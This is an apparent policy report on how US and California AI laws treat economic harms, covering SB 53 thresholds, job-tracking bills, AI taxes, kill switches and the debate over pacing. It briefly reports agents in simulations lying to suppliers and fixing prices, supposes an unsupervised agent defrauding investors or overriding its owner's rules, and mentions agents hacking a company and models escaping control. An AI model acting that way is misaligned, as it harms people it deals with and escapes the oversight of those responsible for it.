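The leading developers' safety frameworks refer to economic damage but set no threshold for jobs or share prices. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage", which is at least a hundred times California's amount. The company tracks only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Such damage alone is therefore not a trigger.

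OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Unemployment could be severe enough, but it would probably fail the last condition because it builds up over months and governments can partly compensate for it.

Google DeepMind's framework, as updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist control. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, set its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Neither company gave a level of unemployment or financial loss at which it would hold back a model.

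These choices are voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires developers to have a framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include theft by an unsupervised model. If a billion-dollar theft by a developer's model is foreseeable, a framework that covers only weapons and cyberattacks would not meet the law's requirements. In simulations, agents already lie to suppliers and fix prices, so developers will find it increasingly hard to argue that such a theft is unforeseeable.

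### Four cases

The results below are a reading of the texts, not a legal ruling. They assume the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because SB 53 doesn't treat models trained with fewer as frontier models.

| Case | Over $1 billion in property loss? | One incident? | Listed conduct? | Covered by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers use a model to replace 100,000 workers | No | No | No | No |
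| An unsupervised agent defrauds investors of $1.2 billion | Yes, if they lost cash | Probably | Yes, theft by false pretense | Probably |
| A person uses AI to spread false news that cuts share values by $5 billion | No, only equity | Yes | No | No |
| An unsupervised cyberattack causes $2 billion in property loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lay-offs are large enough in money terms, since 100,000 workers losing $50,000 each lose $5 billion in a year. But the law doesn't usually treat future wages as property, hundreds of employers made separate decisions, and a lawful dismissal is not a crime. S. 2938 might cover the lay-offs, depending on what "significant" means. They amount to about 0.06% of American jobs and less than a tenth of the lay-offs and discharges in an ordinary month. The case for coverage would be stronger if they all fell on one city or occupation.

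The investor fraud is the hardest of the four. SB 53 treats the agent's conduct as if a human had done it, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether software can commit a crime. But theft by false pretense requires intent to defraud, and the court would still have to decide what counts as intent in an agent. The amount could also be in doubt. Suppose investors paid the agent $700 million in cash for worthless shares, and existing shareholders lost another $500 million when the truth came out. SB 53 doesn't count losses in the value of equity, so only the $700 million would count and the fraud would fall below the threshold, even though losses totaled $1.2 billion.

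The parties could also dispute whether a human supervised the agent. If an employee glanced at a weekly summary of its work, the developer might argue that this was human oversight, and the victims' lawyers would reply that the oversight was not meaningful.

S. 2938 would cover the same fraud if the agent had broken its owner's rules or deceived its owner. The bill sets no minimum loss for such cases, so an agent's unauthorised $5 refund to one customer would also count as a loss-of-control scenario. But the bill might not apply if the owner had told the agent to raise money by any means, because the agent might then have followed its instructions and deceived only the investors.

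SB 53 does not cover the false news for two separate reasons, because the loss is in equity and because a person was in charge. If the loss were in bonds instead of shares, the second reason would still apply. Under S. 2938, the outcome could depend on who the person was. The bill's clause on weaponisation might apply to someone working for a foreign adversary, but it probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary fraudster unless the false news threatened the working of the exchange itself. This gap is less serious than it looks because securities law already forbids what the fraudster did.

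Of the economic harms, SB 53 fits the cyberattack best, but it isn't clear that all of the $2 billion would count as lost property. If an attack stops a retailer's website for a month, much of the cost is lost sales, which may not qualify. S. 2938 would cover the attack if it threatened critical infrastructure or if the model had gone beyond its instructions.

### Whether the definitions should be wider

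The practical argument for narrow definitions is that evaluators can test for the conduct those definitions list. They can give a model access to a simulated company network and see whether the model attacks it, but nobody can simulate a labour market well enough to show whether 100,000 people would lose their jobs. The $1 billion threshold doesn't contribute to this advantage, because no test can show in advance how much a theft will cost.

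Narrow definitions are also easier to enforce fairly. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If "catastrophic risk" included unemployment, the attorney general might be able to challenge Dario Amodei's warning of 10 to 20% unemployment, or a rival's assurance that AI will create jobs. The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but company lawyers would probably still advise executives to stop making forecasts. The public would then know less about what developers expect.

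Trahan's office explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The Act's definition of that risk does not cover lay-offs, so a state law about them would have a good chance of surviving. If Congress added labour markets to the definition, the same clause might block states from acting on them, which gives people who worry about jobs a reason to accept the narrow definition. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported SB 53 even though it does nothing about job losses, so at least one large labour group evidently saw value in a law limited to other dangers.

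The case against narrow definitions is that they miss harm that is slow, lawful or spread across many victims, and economic harm is often all three. An agent that steals $1.1 billion in an afternoon comes under SB 53, but thousands of agents that each overcharge customers by a few dollars a day do not, even if they take ten times as much in a year. Leaving out workforce displacement also looks odd given the privacy committee's own analysis of the bill. The analysis lists displacement among the risks that have already had real-world effects, and describes loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors, which the bill does cover, as less established.

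That objection is weaker than it first appears. An observable harm is a good reason to act, but not necessarily to regulate the developer. The working group's test was whether frontier models add a new risk, and the payroll evidence on young workers doesn't settle that, since the gap began to open with the chatbots of 2023.

The objection is much stronger for theft and fraud. Frontier capability may well matter there, and a model's developer can test for the conduct. Yet the loss still falls outside the law if it is spread over 30 incidents or if an employee looks at a summary once a week. The supervision clause also gives companies a reason to keep someone nominally in charge who checks very little. Legislators could fix both problems without extending the laws to labour markets, by counting related incidents together and by defining what meaningful supervision requires.

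## How to choose a remedy and who should apply it

Frontier AI laws leave out job losses, but members of Congress have proposed many other ways to deal with them, from quarterly reports on lay-offs to public ownership of half of every large AI company. Financial regulators already have their own tools. The right remedy depends largely on who has the information needed to apply it. An employer knows which jobs it has stopped filling, an exchange can see prices falling, and a developer knows what its next model can do. Remedies often fail because the people who must apply them lack this information, or because those who have it don't want to share it.

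### Counting the jobs

In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Major companies and federal agencies would tell the Department of Labor every quarter how AI had affected their jobs, and the department would publish the results, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). They would report lay-offs, new roles, retraining, and positions left unfilled because of AI, according to Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*. Data on unfilled positions is important because the shortfall among young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring.

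The bill's main weakness is that employers would have to report the reason for job cuts as well as the number. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas already counts the reasons companies give. AI was the top reason for the second month running in a May 2026 report, with 21,490 cuts, according to Common Dreams' *California Gov. Hopeful Steyer Proposes Fund to Guarantee Jobs for Workers*. But the firm's Andy Challenger said that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for a data centre could therefore give the same reason, "AI", as one that dismisses 500 because software now does their work.

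Some employers are also wrong about what AI can do. Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal* mentions a study in which companies that had blamed AI for lay-offs began rehiring former employees because the technology fell short. Other employers would have reasons to overstate AI's role to impress investors, or understate it to avoid bad publicity. Unfilled positions are the hardest to report accurately. A manager who recruits 20 graduates instead of the usual 30 may never have opened the other ten posts, and may not know how many of them AI accounts for.

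A better form would ask employers less about their reasons and more about how many people they hired in each occupation and age group, which an inspector can check against the payroll. If firms that use AI and firms that don't both filed these numbers, researchers could estimate AI's effect themselves. They would have much better data, though they would still face the comparison problems that have divided existing studies.

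Developers can see which tasks people give their models, but not what happens to the staff who used to do those tasks. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers voluntarily committed to sharing anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, partly to inform policy on jobs and skills. A bill from Warner and the Republican Ted Budd would create a permanent channel for such data at the Department of Labor. The data would include which tasks people use AI for, where those people are and how their use changes over time, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*.

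Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the Warner-Budd bill, perhaps because it would require little of them. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that participation would be voluntary and that agencies could not draw an "adverse inference" from a refusal. The Labor Department could go to court only if a participating company knowingly misrepresented its data. A developer could therefore decline to take part even if its records showed customers automating whole departments.

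Statistical offices have less reason than employers or AI developers to slant figures on how AI affects jobs. A June 2026 House draft would have told the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI to their surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Surveys are slow and include few people in any one occupation, so they would work best alongside employers' counts and developers' usage data. If the use of AI for insurance claims tripled in a year and insurers' hiring of junior clerks halved, the two figures together would be much stronger evidence that AI was reducing hiring than either alone.

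### Unemployment benefits

American unemployment insurance pays part of a lost wage for up to 26 weeks. A state needs to know that a person had a job, lost it through no fault of their own and is looking for another. It doesn't need to know whether AI was to blame, so mislabelling the cause of a job loss is not a problem. But only about one in four unemployed Americans receives benefits, according to Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that the system was designed for temporary job loss, whereas a claims clerk who loses a job to AI may find that the whole occupation is shrinking.

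Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October 2026. It would extend benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5%, and would pay for education and retraining, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. That trigger is high, since in the recession that began in December 2007, unemployment did not pass 8.5% until March 2009, when the country had already lost more than five million jobs.

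The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill, has a trigger that would react sooner. It is met when a three-month average is at least half a percentage point above an earlier low, which would have happened in early 2008. Such triggers can give false alarms. A similar rule that economists use to spot recessions was triggered in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. But a false alarm only extends some people's benefits for longer than Congress intended, which is less harmful than paying them a year late.

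### Taxing AI to pay for new jobs

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to tax AI and spend the money on jobs. Under his AI Tax and Work Protection Act of August 2026, a large AI company would pay a percentage of either its AI revenue or the value of the tokens it sells (the small pieces of text in which developers measure use), whichever amount is higher. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue. These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase if it rises above that. Casar told the New York Times that using two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token (interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*).

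The money would go to a Work Protection Administration, modelled on the New Deal agency that employed millions in the 1930s. It would give grants for work such as building homes and caring for children and old people. Casar thinks job training alone would not be enough.

The starting rates would not pay for many jobs. Suppose AI companies sell $200 billion of services a year. A 3% tax raises $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. Employing a million people would take a 30% tax, which would reduce those sales. The design's advantage is that it raises more money as AI sales grow, whether or not the companies make a profit.

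Casar also wants the tax to slow job losses, as he wrote in The American Prospect, but at 3% it would barely do that. An employer who pays a clerk $60,000 also owes about $4,600 in payroll tax. If $5,000 worth of AI can do the clerk's work, a 3% tax adds $150 to the cost, and the employer still saves almost the whole salary. Cutting the employer's payroll tax would change the comparison far more. RAND includes this option in *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026), and prefers broad reforms aimed at outcomes to taxes on particular technologies. But the government would need to replace the lost revenue, since RAND estimates that about two-thirds of federal revenue comes from labour.

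Many economists would rather tax profits, because a tax on tokens discourages useful AI as well as AI that replaces people. A hospital that uses a model to check for dangerous drug combinations would pay the same rate as a firm that uses one to replace its call centre staff. Casar replies that profits may have nothing to do with AI, while token sales grow as companies use more of it. That is true, but a company can use a lot of AI without cutting many jobs.

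Free models are a further difficulty, because a firm that downloads one and runs it on its own machines buys no tokens. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, explains that the firm itself would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The tax office would then have to find out why the firm's wage bill had fallen. The firm would have a financial reason to attribute the fall to something other than AI, which would also make its reports to the Department of Labor unreliable if Congress passed both bills.

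### Taxing profits or taking shares

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, proposes taxing digital advertising revenue at 5%, "excess" profits at 50%, and AI use. The taxes would finance an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks.

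Kelly's higher benefits don't require national unemployment to reach a particular level, but his taxes have their own triggers, which may not match the need. An AI company that spends everything it earns on new data centres has no excess profits to tax, even if its models have replaced thousands of people. The advertising tax would bring in money sooner, but mostly from a business that has little to do with displacement. When Kelly first outlined his plan in 2025, a lobbyist asked how anyone could quantify "social destruction" and tax it, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). The bill avoids that problem by taxing revenue, use and profit instead of harm. Robb's objection in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI* still applies: the taxes would take money that developers would otherwise invest in staying ahead of China.

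Senator Bernie Sanders proposes that the government take shares instead of cash. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI to give the government new shares until it owned half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving existing shareholders' stakes. The bill covers data centres, chips and advanced robots as well as models, so it would include Nvidia and Tesla.

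The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year. Sanders puts the fund at $7 trillion, which would give $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for every American. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) should say "a year", since $1,000 a month would require a fund of more than $80 trillion. The magazine makes a more serious objection that the tax would probably reduce the companies' value, and therefore the payments.

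A payment of $1,000 a year to everyone would not replace a lost salary. The stronger argument for Sanders's bill is that it would give the public power over AI companies. A public commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare ahead of profit. This responds to the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that people will lose influence when nobody needs their work. But owning shares would also give the government a conflict of interest, because limiting what AI companies may sell would reduce the value of its own fund. The fund would also shrink if AI shares crashed, just when other tax revenue was falling.

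### Why an unemployment trigger misses the young

So far, the clearest sign of possible displacement is a fall in the hiring of young people, which barely affects national unemployment. Suppose the labour force is 170 million, and five million Americans aged 22 to 25 would normally work in the occupations most exposed to AI. A 19% shortfall, as in the American payroll study, would mean 950,000 missing jobs. If everyone who would have held those jobs were unemployed, the national rate would rise from 4% to about 4.6%. Even if all five million were unemployed, it would reach only about 6.9%.

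| Proposal | What sets it off | Effect if unemployment rose from 4% to 4.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits | Unemployment of 8.5% | None |
| Schatz's emergency response | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | None |
| Casar's tax | Sales of AI; the rate rises when unemployment passes 5% | Stays at its starting rate |
| Kelly's taxes and benefits | Advertising revenue, AI use and excess profits | No change in the rates |
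| Sanders's public stake | AI receipts above $200 million | No change in the stake |

(The second row is a plan from Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, which Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?* describes.)

The real effect would be smaller still, because the unemployment rate does not count people who stay at university or settle for other work as unemployed. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an automated summary, indicates that Casar's tax would follow a broader measure that includes people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work. That measure would include a few more of the 950,000, but not those who stay at university or settle for other work. A trigger based on a half-point rise might work if all the jobs vanished within a few months, but the shortfall in the payroll study built up over three and a half years.

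A lower trigger also wouldn't help most of these people, because graduates who have never been hired usually can't claim unemployment insurance. KTVZ's *Wyden, colleagues introduce bill to overhaul unemployment insurance* (2023) describes an earlier Wyden bill that would pay $250 a week to jobseekers outside the normal system, including those new to the labour force. Because this allowance would be permanent, it wouldn't need a trigger.

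If Congress does want a trigger, it could use the hiring rate for people under 26, or the share of them who are neither working nor studying. Payroll companies hold detailed figures, but a small group's numbers vary a lot from month to month. A rise in interest rates could also set off such a trigger. That hardly matters if the trigger starts benefits, since young people who can't find work need help whatever the reason, but a tax would make AI companies pay for something they didn't cause.

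### Halting a market and switching off an agent

Exchanges can stop trading without knowing why prices are falling. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally halts the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These circuit breakers work equally well whether the cause is a fake photograph, many similar AI agents or a genuine panic. The pause gives people time to check whether the news is true.

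Circuit breakers can also backfire. China introduced one in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it had shut the market twice. Many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the next halt. Circuit breakers also don't prevent manipulation that moves prices only slightly, such as the fake Pentagon image, after which prices dipped 0.3%, or price-fixing, where prices are stable and too high.

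A kill switch stops one firm's trading instead of everyone's. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The standard example of why this is needed is Knight Capital, an American broker whose faulty software sent out millions of unintended orders in 2012. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. Each firm should hold its own switch, because it can see its orders and knows what they were supposed to be. But its staff have to notice the problem, which is easy when an agent sends too many orders and harder when it spoofs, because it may look like an unusually good trader.

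Switching off an agent is also harder if the firm depends on it. If a fund cancels its trading agent's orders, it still holds whatever the agent has already bought, perhaps without the hedges the agent was about to place. The problem is worse outside trading. Suppose a bank's AI system screens a million payments a day for fraud, and the staff who remain can check 20,000. If the bank turns the system off, it must either hold up 98% of payments or let them through unchecked. Its managers will be very reluctant to turn it off, and criminals may be able to predict which option they would choose.

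The usefulness of a kill switch depends on the plan for the hours after someone uses it. A bank, for example, might keep an older fraud program running, or agree in advance to let small payments through. Supervisors can make the bank rehearse this plan, much as the Bank of England plans to test firms against AI threats in 2027. Outsiders mostly have to ask the bank which of its services depend on which systems.

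According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would also require companies that build advanced AI to be able to suspend or shut down their systems, including by cutting off users. That could be vital if a model escaped control. But it could also cut off hundreds of banks at once, so a developer would need to know which customers can't do without the service, and those customers would need a substitute ready.

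Rules for shared suppliers address banks' dependence on the same company. Since January 2025, European supervisors have been able to oversee the technology companies that matter most to finance, and British regulators have had similar powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates. Each bank knows its own suppliers, but only a supervisor who collects every bank's list can see that they all rely on the same one. These powers could apply to a frontier developer because many banks use its models, regardless of how capable the models are. Regulators can use them to force a supplier to prepare for failures, but can't create a second supplier where only one is good enough.

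### Testing, early access and limits on release

Developers have the best information about a model before its release, and they share some of it with outside testers. Tests are better at finding dangerous behaviour than at predicting lay-offs, so laws on testing have given little weight to economic harms other than large thefts and property damage.

Concern about market disruption also affects decisions about giving defenders early access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first partly to protect banks, as the American authorities' meeting with bank chiefs showed. Whoever chooses the recipients has to know which organisations maintain the software that everyone else relies on. Choosing too few leaves some of that software unprotected, but each extra recipient adds to the risk that the model leaks. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, and the leaks are independent,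 the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200.

In June 2026, President Trump's administration introduced limits on releasing AI models for security reasons. An executive order asked developers to give the government early access to their models. An analysis published by Lawfare in October describes this as a voluntary arrangement of up to 30 days, under an order that disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's analyst calls the result a licensing system in practice.

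Export controls exist mainly to protect national security and foreign policy, so a forecast of lay-offs would be a poor legal basis for using them. The 19-day withdrawal was far too short to affect hiring, which firms plan months ahead, but it was a long time for any firm that had built a daily service on one of those models. Officials who limit releases for security reasons therefore need to know who already depends on a model, and the obvious way to find out is to check the developer's customer records.

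### The argument over pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Trump responded two days later that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

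In this exchange, the side that opposed slowing down made the economic argument. In WLRN's account, the calls for a slower pace followed warnings that AI could kill everyone and an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Trump worried about the companies' survival, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that he sees the industry as an engine of the stock market. Later in September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Amodei, Altman and Musk, signed a voluntary accord. It deals largely with measures such as internal and external safety audits, which do not in themselves slow the companies down.

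Some politicians connect the pace of AI development with jobs. Sanders and Casar announced a bill in September to ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Defending the bill in an interview, Casar said AI companies "are trying to get rid of a huge number of people's jobs", according to Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026). Others want a pause to give Congress time. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt all frontier development, told the Associated Press that legislators move slowly and would need a pause to write good laws.

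The argument that only a slower pace will protect workers starts from Korinek's concern that the same number of lost jobs causes far more unemployment when the losses come quickly and new work is hard to find. Benefits can replace some of the lost income, but they don't create vacancies or teach anyone a new trade. Congress also may not fund them. Kelly's and Sanders's bills had no co-sponsors when they were introduced, and existing benefits don't reach most unemployed people.

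Economic theory gives this side some support. *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the harm it may do. The best policy in that model is gradual adoption that differs by sector, with taxes on AI use that fall as people learn how dangerous it is. Casar's tax instead starts low and rises once the damage appears. Acemoglu and Lensman's approach makes more sense for irreversible harm, and Casar's for harm that a government can compensate.

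But Acemoglu and Lensman write about the adoption of AI, and a halt at the frontier would still let firms, like the call centre's owner, replace people with existing models. A regulator who wanted to slow that would have to target employers. Slowing frontier development mostly protects people whose work today's models can't do. It also requires information about every serious training run, including those in China, and becomes less effective each time a better method lets someone do more with less computing power.

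Opponents of delay argue that it holds back the gains for everyone and that compensating the losers would be cheaper. That depends on how large the gains are. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, if AI adds 0.07 points a year to productivity, as Acemoglu estimates, a one-year delay leaves output about $21 billion lower than it would have been in each year until AI's gains run out. On Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate, 1.3 points, the loss is $390 billion a year. Paying a million displaced workers $50,000 each costs $50 billion. Compensation is therefore cheaper than delay if AI is very productive, but not if it is only slightly better than the people it replaces.

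People who expect AI to transform the economy have the best reason to fear for jobs, but if they are right, delay would also lose the most output, and there would be the most money to compensate workers. People who expect small gains would lose little by waiting, but many of them see less need to wait because they don't think AI will displace many people. The calculation also makes delay look better than it is, because a year's pause avoids the $50 billion only if workers use the year to move into other jobs. If they don't, the country loses the output and still has to pay the compensation.

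Le Quesne and colleagues conclude that the literature favours steering AI and sharing its gains over slowing it down. That seems right for the jobs that current models threaten, since a pause would come too late. The conclusion is less convincing for AI that could do nearly all paid work, because new jobs might not appear and a large tax on a few very powerful companies might be impossible to collect. Xavier Oberson, a tax professor in Geneva, argues in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that we should study an AI tax now, because international agreement on one could take many years.

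### What the new Congress could pass

All these federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will be much friendlier to them, as Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles both taxes and unemployment insurance, and would normally become its chair.

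Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. They could pass a tax with a simple majority through the procedure for budget bills, but Trump could still veto it. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That makes the taxes Casar and Kelly propose unlikely before 2029, unless unemployment rises enough to frighten both parties.

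The bills on information have a better chance of passing because they already have Republican sponsors. So does the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve federal tracking of lay-offs and forecasts of automation. These bills would cost the AI companies almost nothing. Some Republicans might also support longer unemployment benefits in a recession, as they have before.

Congress is handling frontier oversight separately from labour measures. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. House leaders have also discussed a single panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs oppose it because it would take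 work away from them. Casar's bill went to the labour and tax committees, neither of which specialises in testing models.
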